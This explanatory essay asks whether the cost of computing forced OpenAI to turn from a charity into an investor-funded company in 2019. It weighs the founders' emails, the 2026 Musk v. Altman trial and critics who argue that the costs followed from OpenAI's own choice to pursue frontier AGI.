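# Did the cost of computing force OpenAI to commercialize?

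## OpenAI's change from charity to company, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. By the spring of 2026 it was valued at $852 billion and was moving toward a stock market listing, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). It began in December 2015 as a charity, and donations provided most of its funding for the first three years. Its eleven founders included the investor Sam Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In March 2019 its leaders set up a company, controlled by the charity, that could take money from investors. They have since said that they had no real alternative, because computing power for advanced AI cost far more than donors would ever give. Critics reply that OpenAI chose those costs, or that it could have met them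 another way.

The founders planned to hire some of the best researchers in the field, publish the work and share any patents, with no duty to earn anyone a return. Their stated goal was AI that would benefit humanity as a whole. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014, and the founders did not want a single company to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman told a federal court in 2026 that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," OPB reported.

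### What a charity may do with money

The charity, OpenAI Inc., is now called the OpenAI Foundation, though OpenAI Nonprofit is a clearer name for the years before 2019. Like most American charities, it falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It has no owners. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the charity pays no income tax on what it earns from pursuing its purpose. In exchange, it can pay its staff reasonable salaries but cannot distribute profits to its founders, directors or anyone else, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable use. Because a share in a company is a claim on its profits and leftover assets, a charity cannot sell shares in itself.

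A charity can do many other things, more than people tend to think. Nonprofit hospitals bill their patients, universities charge tuition, and both borrow large sums by issuing bonds. A charity may sell goods and services at a profit as long as it keeps the profit, though it owes ordinary corporate tax on business unrelated to its mission and can lose its charitable status if it does too much such business. It may also take out loans, invest its savings, and own all or part of a company that can sell shares to outsiders.

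Loans and sales suit a hospital better than an AI laboratory with no product. A lender wants to see the income that will repay the loan, and a customer wants something that already works. Shareholders will fund ventures that may well fail, because a success can repay them many times over, but a charity cannot sell shares in itself. For the same reason, OpenAI Nonprofit could offer researchers only a salary, while Google could also offer stock.

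Every charity of OpenAI's size has to file a Form 990, an annual public return that lists its income, spending and highest salaries, so OpenAI's finances before 2019 are far easier to inspect than those of a private start-up. The state attorney general usually enforces a charity's obligations, and a donor who thinks a charity has misused a gift has a harder time bringing a case.

### Why training uses so much compute

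Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Laboratories buy it as chips or rent it by the hour from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which are very long lists of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training starts with those numbers set more or less at random. The computer takes an example, say a passage of text with the next word hidden, uses the parameters to calculate a guess, measures how wrong the guess was, and then nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made it less wrong. It repeats this billions of times. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb for the total:

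arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word fragments in the training text)

Two of the six operations go into making the guess and four into working out the corrections. Training a model with one billion parameters on ten billion word fragments therefore takes 60 billion billion operations, which a chip sustaining 30 trillion operations a second would finish in about 23 days. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text, takes a hundred times as many operations, and the same chip would need more than six years. To finish in 23 days, the laboratory has to run a hundred chips at once and pay for all of them.

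The final training run is also only part of the cost. Researchers use compute to test many designs and settings before they find one that works. Systems that learn by playing games need even more, because other processors have to simulate the games.

Researchers use the term "scaling" for the strategy of improving AI mainly by adding compute, data and parameters. The formula gives the cost of a model of a given size, but it can't determine how large a model OpenAI needed. A laboratory that studies small models can operate on a modest budget, while one that wants to stay at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable systems, has to match the spending of its richest rivals. Much of the disagreement about OpenAI is over whether its mission required it to stay at the frontier.

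### From the founding to Microsoft's investment

The main events fit into less than four years.

- December 2015: the founders incorporate OpenAI Nonprofit and announce it to the public, with $1 billion in pledges from backers.
- Summer and autumn 2017: Altman, Brockman, Musk and Sutskever discuss creating a for-profit company. The talks break down over who would control it.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the board.
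- March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, a company that OpenAI Nonprofit controls, that employs most of the staff and that can take investment, with a cap on what investors may earn.
- July 2019: Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion.

OpenAI sold nothing at the time of the last two events. It released its first commercial product, paid access to a language model, in June 2020. "Commercialize" therefore covers both taking on investors in 2019 and selling to customers from 2020, and an argument for one may not justify the other.

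The order of events is consistent with the cost of computing pushing OpenAI to commercialize, since its leaders were already discussing a company in 2017 and created one two years later, when they still lacked the money. But it is also consistent with other explanations. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) recounts that Musk said he left because of a conflict with his role at Tesla, his car company, which was developing its own AI. Shortly before he left, however, he had proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and the other founders had refused. Altman later testified to concerns about Musk's attempts to gain more control. OpenAI therefore fell out with its best-known donor about a year before it turned to investors. Musk gave about $38 million in total, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* dates his gifts from 2016 to 2020, so some money kept arriving after he left.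 It is hard to tell from the dates alone how much the new company was a response to the price of chips and how much to the loss of a donor.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and filed a new one in federal court in Oakland on August 5. By the trial in spring 2026, he had dropped his fraud claims, and two main claims remained.

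The first claim was breach of charitable trust. A charity that accepts money for a specific purpose has to honor the donor's terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations. OpenAI would be open source, meaning that anyone could use and modify its software, and it would remain a nonprofit. The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Brockman had profited personally from the change. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control.

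Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and order a payment to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to himself. Legum gave the amount as $134 billion, while *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gave it as $150 billion.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had given each side some encouragement before the trial. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion into a more conventional company because Musk "has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits," as quoted in Fortune (2025). California's attorney general declined to join the suit a month later. In January 2026, however, the judge let the charitable-trust claim go to trial, though she said the evidence was unclear. She then split the trial in two, with liability first and remedies afterwards if needed, and limited the jury to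 advising her on a decision she would make herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman gave the time limit as three years. Musk filed the federal complaint in August 2024, so the limit went back to August 2021, more than two years after OpenAI had announced OpenAI LP. The jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, so they did not rule on the substance of the claims.

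No court has decided whether the 2019 change was justified, and a full ruling probably would not have settled the question. The legal issue was whether Musk's gifts carried binding terms and whether OpenAI broke them. The answer would not have shown whether the change was necessary, because OpenAI could have broken a promise it could not afford to keep, or made an unnecessary change that broke no promise.

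Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On May 26, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust claims. An appeal looks difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as the jury's finding about when Musk learned what he needed to know. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought successful challenges on this ground were very rare because the rule is usually clear.

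As of early December 2026, there is no report of a Ninth Circuit decision, and press coverage does not make clear whether Musk has followed through on the appeal. The verdict evidently still stood in late November, when *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described Musk as having lost in May. That story was about a different lawsuit, which has no bearing on why OpenAI took investors in 2019. In that case, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear it in March 2027.

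### What the trial put on the record

The lawsuit's evidence is more useful than its verdict on the question of cost. AI Law Wiki noted that the public exhibits include emails from OpenAI's founding in 2015. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the conversion was necessary to secure the capital for advanced AI, according to AI Law Wiki.

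The witnesses had a great deal at stake. Brockman told the court that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Musk has owned a competitor, xAI, since 2023. An email from 2017 about the price of hardware is better evidence of what the founders believed than anyone's account nine years later. However, the people who wrote the emails were often bargaining over who would run the new company, which gave them reasons to overstate or understate the need for money, and each side's lawyers then picked the emails that helped their client. The tax filings and technical record of those years provide a check on both the testimony and the emails.

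The question is whether the cost of compute left OpenAI no way to pursue its mission except by taking investors and seeking revenue. There are three main answers:

- The necessity argument: yes, it forced the change, because the mission needed more compute than donations could ever buy.
- The choice view: no, because the costs followed from OpenAI's own decision to pursue scale at the frontier, and it cannot use them to excuse what it did to pay them.
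- The form objection: OpenAI did need far more capital, but it did not have to raise it on the terms it chose.

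## The case that computing costs left no other way

OpenAI's leaders have argued publicly since 2019 that commercializing was necessary. In a motion asking a federal judge to rule without a trial, OpenAI (2025) said it was clear by 2017 that the mission would take more capital than donations alone could raise. Altman had told Musk in an October 2022 text message that OpenAI "saw no alternative to a structure change". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that the lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts made public. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

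Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI's mission requires it to build AGI, or at least to work at the frontier.
2. Frontier work needs compute that costs billions of dollars a year.
3. Donors will not give billions of dollars a year.
4. Investors will provide that much if they can earn a return.

The conclusion is that OpenAI had to take investors.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If OpenAI could have served its mission by studying small models or advising governments, the price of the largest computers would not have mattered. If frontier work had cost only tens of millions of dollars a year, a few rich donors could have covered it. If donors had been willing to give billions, OpenAI would not have needed investors. And if investors had refused too, setting up a company would have brought OpenAI the drawbacks of shareholders without the money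 for computers.

The argument also has to use the same sum of money in every premise. Proof that donors will never give $5 billion a year would not show that they would refuse a laboratory that needs $150 million. Saying "had to" also assumes that nobody else would pay, whether customers, lenders, governments or a rich parent company. The argument depends on this unstated assumption because its four premises don't rule out those sources.

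### A mission that required the frontier

The fullest early statement of this case is *OpenAI LP* (2019), the announcement of the new company. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". OpenAI gave its reason for building AGI, rather than studying it or campaigning about it, in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. In the draft that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the organization "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI changed society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

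On this view, the charity was a means to the mission, and its founders could replace it if it stopped working. Sutskever told the jury that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

However, the Charter draft is less strict than the argument needs. Under the draft, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. The draft also commits OpenAI to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI could therefore succeed without building AGI itself, so the case for frontier work rests on the claim that laboratories lose influence when they fall behind.

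OpenAI's legal purpose was even looser. Its December 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. An April 2020 amendment added the reference to AGI. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* acknowledged that the organization had "rephrased" its mission when it created the company, though its leaders maintained that the goal had not changed.

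Those who make this case have some early evidence. In June 2015, six months before the charity was founded, Altman proposed to Musk that "the mission would be to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The two men had therefore privately aimed at AGI from the start, rather than inventing the aim in 2019 to justify taking investors. But that aim did not necessarily require OpenAI to match Google's spending, since in 2015 the founders did not expect computers to be the main expense.

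### The price of frontier compute

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which came from talented people, and that massive computing clusters "play a less important role". He thought computers might also be too slow, but said there was no way to tell. Sixteen months later he had changed his mind. OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) reproduces the emails in which he explained why. These emails are the best evidence that the concern about compute was real at the time.

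In a June 2017 email, Sutskever described a change in what a big cluster could do. Previously, a laboratory with thousands of chips could run many experiments at once but could not make any one of them much faster, so a university group with a few machines could keep up with Google on the experiments that mattered. Then engineers learned to split a single training run across hundreds of chips, which let a rich laboratory run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

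In July he added that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers struggle to keep the whole problem in their heads, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Because the length of a run is more or less fixed, the number and speed of the chips determine the largest experiment anyone can try. He argued that cleverness cannot make up for a slow computer, just as it cannot make up for a particle accelerator too small to reveal how physics works. OpenAI then had 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000.

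He asked for comparatively little money. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. Spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially, but he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

That was a total, and OpenAI's leaders later described the same period differently. In OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), a post from the week after Musk first sued, they wrote that in early 2017 they began calculating how much compute AGI might plausibly require, and understood that they would need "billions of dollars per year". They did not publish the calculation with the post. The figures that OpenAI's leaders and Musk gave at different times do not all measure the same thing:

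| Date | Who gave the figure | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever, in an email | Under $10 billion, for hardware | In total, until AGI |
| November 2017 | Brockman, in private notes | At most $150 million | 2018 |
| December 2018 | Musk, in an email | Billions | Every year, starting at once |
| March 2019 | Brockman and Sutskever, in the announcement | Billions, for compute and staff | "Upcoming years" |
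| March 2024 | OpenAI, in its post on Musk | Billions | Every year, as seen in 2017 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, in its post on its structure | About $10 billion | In total, as estimated in 2019 |

Only Musk's email and the post that OpenAI wrote in reply to his lawsuit put the need at billions in each year.

Spending that grows exponentially can reach billions a year while the total stays below $10 billion. Sutskever gave no growth rate, but suppose, for illustration, that spending starts at $18 million, the top of his range for the first year, and triples every year. The annual bill reaches about $1.5 billion in the fifth year and $4.4 billion in the sixth, and the six years together cost $6.6 billion. On a path like this, OpenAI would need billions a year, but not until around 2021 or 2022.

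Brockman's notes fit this reading. He put the need for 2018 at no more than $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to answer Musk's selective quotations from them. In December 2018, three months before the announcement, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years "even with aggressive growth". OpenAI took investors before it was short of money, to prepare for bills that its leaders expected later. That was reasonable, since a data center takes years to plan and build, but it means the case for necessity depended on a forecast.

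Forecasts about AI in 2017, including Sutskever's, were unreliable. In the same July email he predicted that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by the summer of 2020. His $10 billion estimate was a similar guess, and apparently too low. By the end of 2024 OpenAI's leaders were writing that they would "once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined".

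Sutskever gave the jury a simpler reason in 2026. He testified that to make progress in AI, "you need a big computer", "because the brain is a big computer", with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections between them. The exchange was reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AM 870 The Answer. Sutskever traced the discussion of a for-profit company to OpenAI's victory over a professional Dota 2 player in August 2017. The comparison with the brain helps explain why he expected AGI to need enormous machines. Their price also depends on how much arithmetic each connection stands for and how cheap chips become, so it can't be worked out from the comparison alone. The emails about clusters and training times support his case much better.

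OpenAI's leaders also changed how they described the pressure to scale. On March 6, 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP, with the explanation that, because of the exponential growth of compute investments across the field, "we've needed to scale much faster than we'd planned". In the version published five days later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had seen the most dramatic AI systems use the most compute, and had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". The wording could have changed for many reasons, and one edit is not an admission that OpenAI had a choice, but the published version describes faster scaling as a decision rather than a need.

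### Reluctant donors and willing investors

OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 post that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Its leaders thought AGI would cost $10 billion, more than seventy times that total. They wrote that none of them, Musk least of all, had expected a nonprofit to be able to raise billions a year.

At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2019, Altman said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Brockman, also speaking there, called AGI "a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared Altman's remark with the fundraising of the United Way, a charity that reported raising $4.6 billion every year. At that rate, the United Way raises $10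 billion in a little over two years. Altman therefore had reason to say "probably", since his comparison holds if OpenAI needed many billions every year but not if it needed $10 billion altogether. But the United Way is an established charity with an enormous base of support, so its income is weak evidence of what anyone would give to a laboratory whose central project many experts considered decades away.

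In the draft announcement, OpenAI's leaders had also written, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". They cut the sentence before publication and wrote instead that no existing legal structure they knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. The cut sentence is more direct and easier to check, because readers can ask how hard the leaders had tried to raise money.

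OpenAI's leaders were also less sure in 2017 than the 2024 post suggests. Musk was more pessimistic about donors than Brockman was. Brockman recorded in his November notes that Musk had told him "no one's gonna give you this amount of money" and that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". Brockman commented that "one of the two of us is not based in reality", and he looked forward to outdoing Musk at fundraising. According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever preferred a company but would have carried on within the nonprofit if it could have raised enough.

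The evidence about investors is firmer. In January 2018 Brockman reported to Musk on conversations with people whom he and Sutskever had persuaded that AGI might arrive within ten years. There was "appetite for donations" from them, he wrote, and "very large appetite for investments". These were the same people, hearing the same pitch, and they were apparently willing to put in more if they could get something back. (Brockman wanted the company himself, which is a reason for some caution about his summary.)

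OpenAI LP offered investors a capped return. Those in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The company could also give its staff something like start-up stock, which mattered because the billions in the announcement were for attracting and keeping people as well as for computers. It raised more than $100 million in its first round, and Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year.

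This success was not assured. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at his company had been very skeptical of OpenAI's claims, AM 870 The Answer reported. Microsoft also wanted to compete with Google in AI research, so a share of the profits was not its only reason to invest. Altman told Musk in March 2019 that the first investors all understood they "should never expect a profit". That seems to conflict with the idea that they would invest only for a return, although a small chance of a hundredfold gain may attract people who expect to lose their money.

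The argument so far concerns taking money from investors rather than selling products. In March 2019, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they could build the most value by working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and that they hoped to work out how to produce a return once they had created safe AGI. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital, "so we built our first product". If that is right, OpenAI started selling products because it needed investors' money to pay for computing.

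### Musk's emails of 2018

The best support for the argument comes from Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI over its commercialization. In November 2015 he urged the founders to announce far more than the $100 million they planned, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In 2017 he and the others agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). That September he had his wealth manager register one.

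On January 31, 2018, long after the talks over control had broken down, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two ways to avoid this, a major expansion of either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work. Expanding OpenAI, he wrote, "would require a major increase in funds donated", so he still regarded donations as a possible route, at least in theory.

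The next morning he forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom he had hired away to Tesla. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might now be spending half a billion a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford out of annual profits of around $20 billion. He strongly suspected that computing power would be necessary for AGI and perhaps sufficient, because the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. He concluded that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete seriously with its existing funding model. He thought its most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that sales of self-driving cars would pay for the research.

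The phrase "cash cow" was Karpathy's, but Musk endorsed the plan. He told Brockman and Sutskever that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

Karpathy had also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but he advised against relying on it. He wrote that a company would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would take a long time and draw attention away from research, and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". OpenAI cites his email, which does support its case on the cost of competing with Google and the limits of its own funding, but Karpathy recommended a different way to pay. Musk wanted a parent company with revenue of its own.

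In his last email on the subject, on December 26, 2018, ten months after he left the board, Elon Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Musk wrote these emails five or six years before he first sued, and OpenAI published them to answer his claims. Since even its opponent had agreed that cost was a problem, it is very hard to maintain that OpenAI's leaders invented the problem afterwards as a cover for getting rich. The December email is especially strong evidence because Musk wrote it after leaving OpenAI. In February he was still promoting the Tesla plan, and as Tesla's chief executive he had an interest in believing that only Tesla could pay.

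It is harder to tell from the emails whether the belief was true. Musk had not reached it independently. Sutskever had been sending him estimates of the hardware OpenAI needed since the summer of 2017, and Karpathy had come from the same small laboratory. Musk also changed his mind quickly. By OpenAI's account, in mid-January 2018 he agreed to a plan to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public and declared the long-term funding problem solved. Two weeks later he rejected the plan and considered failure certain.

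He also gave the 0% only as OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google, which is a narrower question than whether computing costs forced it to commercialize. Someone who doubts that the mission required OpenAI to keep pace with Google can accept every figure in the email without concluding that it had to take investors.

Musk's December forecast, taken literally, was wrong. OpenAI did not get billions per year immediately, but it raised a little over $1.1 billion in 2019 and released ChatGPT three years later. Its leaders wrote in 2026 that they had "made much more progress than Elon thought possible". OpenAI did later need billions per year, so Musk was closer on the scale of the spending than on the deadline. But OpenAI's success with less than he called the minimum makes it harder to argue that the minimum was real.

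## The case that the costs were OpenAI's own choice

People who think the costs were OpenAI's own choice can agree that frontier AI costs billions, and that investors will pay for it but donors won't. They reject the claim that OpenAI's mission required it to work at the frontier. In their view, the costs were necessary only because OpenAI's leaders chose the goal of reaching AGI first, or close to first.

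Some of the best evidence for this view is OpenAI's announcement that its leaders had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". If they had kept to the old pace, they would still have known that bigger systems did better, but they would not have faced such a large bill so soon.

The word "decided" is an admission that a slower plan existed and that the leaders could have stayed with it, at least for a while. It doesn't show whether that plan would have worked, or whether it would have saved money or only postponed the spending.

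The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) quotes Altman's 2022 account. He said that OpenAI's leaders "did not expect massive scale to be as important" as it proved, and that by 2019 they had realized the mission would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. In this account, OpenAI kept the same goal but found it more expensive than expected. That is believable, and it fits Sutskever's 2017 emails. But learning what the mission would cost was different from deciding to pay for it. Still, people often say they "decided" to do something when they felt they had no real choice, so the answer depends largely on what counts as being forced.

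### Three meanings of "forced"

Suppose a woman misses her train to a friend's wedding and pays $300 for a taxi. Afterwards she says she had to. She could mean any of three things:

- **No alternative existed.** There was nothing else she could have done. This is false, because she could have gone home.
- **Every alternative defeated her goal.** The next bus would have arrived after the ceremony, so only a taxi could get her there to see it.
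- **Every alternative was worse.** The bus would have arrived in time, but it was slow and crowded.

OpenAI was not forced to commercialize in the strictest sense, because it could have carried on at its existing size for some time. It had around 100 staff in March 2019 and, by Altman's estimate a few months earlier, enough money for about two years. In the loosest sense, "forced" means only that its leaders thought the new plan was better, which is true of almost everyone who changes a plan. OpenAI needed a stronger reason than that, because it had told donors and the public that it would be free of any need to earn a return.

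The necessity argument therefore has to be that every alternative would have defeated the goal. This kind of necessity is conditional on the goal, so whether the woman had to take the taxi depends on what she wanted. She had to take it if she wanted to see the ceremony, but if she wanted to celebrate with her friend, she could have taken the bus and arrived for dinner. Likewise, it may be true that OpenAI had to take investors if it wanted to build AGI at the frontier. To conclude that it had to take investors, one has to add that it had to want to build AGI at the frontier.

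Every cost depends on some goal, so choosing a costly goal does not by itself make the costs OpenAI's own fault. We would not blame a children's hospital for the cost of treating children, because that is its purpose. The argument that OpenAI chose its costs therefore works only if pursuing frontier AGI was just one of the ways it could have fulfilled its purpose.

### What OpenAI existed to do

The founders announced OpenAI as a charity whose goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). They said that freedom from financial obligations would let them focus on doing good. They hoped OpenAI would grow into "a leading research institution" by the time human-level AI came within reach, but they did not say that OpenAI would build it. Backers had pledged $1 billion, and the founders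 expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

OpenAI described itself to the authorities in similar terms. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it promised to release its research results regularly and share software under open-source licenses, according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A copy of the story in The Himalayan Times adds that OpenAI did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form*, which California's attorney general received on August 28, 2017, repeated the phrase about financial return and stated that OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and work as part of a larger community. The founders were discussing a for-profit company that same summer.

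But OpenAI was already describing its mission more narrowly elsewhere. On a web page from about 2017, it said that its mission was "to build safe AGI" and spread the benefits widely. In the final Charter of April 2018, OpenAI combined the two versions. It promised to "attempt to directly build" AGI, but also allowed for helping others to build it instead.

The founding aim does not entail the attempt to build AGI. A person can want AI to benefit humanity and think that somebody else should build it, or that nobody will for a century. To get from the broad aim to the narrow one, OpenAI's leaders needed several further beliefs:

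1. AGI might arrive soon enough to plan for.
2. Whoever builds it will have a great deal of control over who benefits.
3. A laboratory behind the frontier will have little influence on how that goes.
4. OpenAI would do better with that control than whoever would otherwise have it.

Someone who holds all four of these beliefs has good reason to try to build AGI, and many thoughtful people held them. But they are judgments about technology and politics, and OpenAI's charitable status did not require its leaders to make them.

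The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan saw this at the time. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post he wrote the day after the announcement, he said the people who accepted OpenAI's reasons were mostly those who gave AGI a serious chance in the near term, something like 5% or more. "Under that belief", he wrote, OpenAI needed to raise the money to keep any influence over the field. He did not share the belief, and put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10%, but he thought reasonable people could expect it within ten years. He also noticed that many critics understood the argument but did not think OpenAI believed it. The private emails, most of which became public years later, suggest that OpenAI did.

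The emails also show that the aim of developing AI early is older than the charity. In May 2015, Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Critics therefore can't argue that OpenAI began with a modest research program and drifted into a race. But the
 goal was still a choice, and what the founders told the public that December was broader than what they had told each other.

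In an interview in April 2019, three weeks after the announcement of OpenAI LP, Brockman said that the true mission "isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. "Our goal isn't to be the ones to build it," he added. If he meant that, the mission explains why OpenAI needed billions of dollars only if OpenAI could not help AGI go well without trying to build it.

### What it could have done for less

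The founding aim left room for a lot of work in which salaries are the main cost:

- **Safety research.** This is work on keeping AI systems from doing things their designers never intended. Researchers can develop many methods on small models, though they can't use a small model to study a fault that appears only in large ones.
- **Open tools.** OpenAI was already giving away software that other researchers used in their own experiments.
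- **Evaluation and forecasting.** Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee that measuring and forecasting AI was one of three areas he wanted to concentrate on, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). An outside evaluator needs access to other laboratories' systems, however, and they can refuse.
- **Policy and standards.** In the Charter, OpenAI expected to publish less of its ordinary research in future and said that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.
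- **More efficient methods.** A laboratory can look for ways to get the same results from less data and computing, which does advance digital intelligence and would help everyone else in the field.

In 2019 OpenAI had teams for safety, policy and capabilities (what AI systems can do). It moved all three into the new company and left the charity with educational programs and some policy initiatives. If cost had been the only consideration, the safety and policy teams could probably have stayed in the charity. Perhaps the leaders wanted safety researchers to work closely with the people building the systems. That is a sensible reason to keep both groups in one organization, but it has little to do with the cost of computing.

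The Charter answers that advocacy alone would not be enough. That rules out a campaign group, but it less clearly rules out a research laboratory that builds tools, tests other people's systems and runs experiments of moderate size. OpenAI's leaders would presumably say that such a laboratory would have little influence on how AI develops. They may be right, but the Charter doesn't give an argument for that view.

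It is very hard to say how much good this cheaper program would have done. It would probably not have produced ChatGPT, and it might have had no effect on what Google built. But a critic can refute the claim that every alternative defeated the mission by showing only that this program would have served it to a worthwhile degree. OpenAI can reply that this standard is too low, since a charity ought to pursue its mission as effectively as it can. It would then be using "forced" in the loosest sense, to mean that it took investors because it judged the alternatives to be worse.

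### The critics

Karen Hao, a journalist who spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, has made this case more fully than anyone else. Her profile for MIT Technology Review, *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), described OpenAI's goal as to be "the first to create" AGI, so that the technology would be safe and its benefits evenly spread. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of her article, explained that OpenAI had found it needed far more money "to keep pace with corporate rivals". OpenAI had to keep pace with those rivals only because it had chosen to compete with them.

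She developed the argument in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. In a blog post about the book, Christopher Wink quoted her conclusion that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". Her publisher, Penguin Random House, said the AI industry needs such enormous resources because of its "vision of success".

In the interview *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, Hao said that OpenAI could have improved its algorithms to use less data and computing, which would have been slower. But OpenAI had defined the pursuit of beneficial AGI as one in which "the victor takes all", and in a contest like that an organization has to move fast. Hao argues that this definition created the urgency. Her argument is better than the claim that scale was useless, because it holds even if OpenAI's strategy made sense for someone who accepted its picture of the race.

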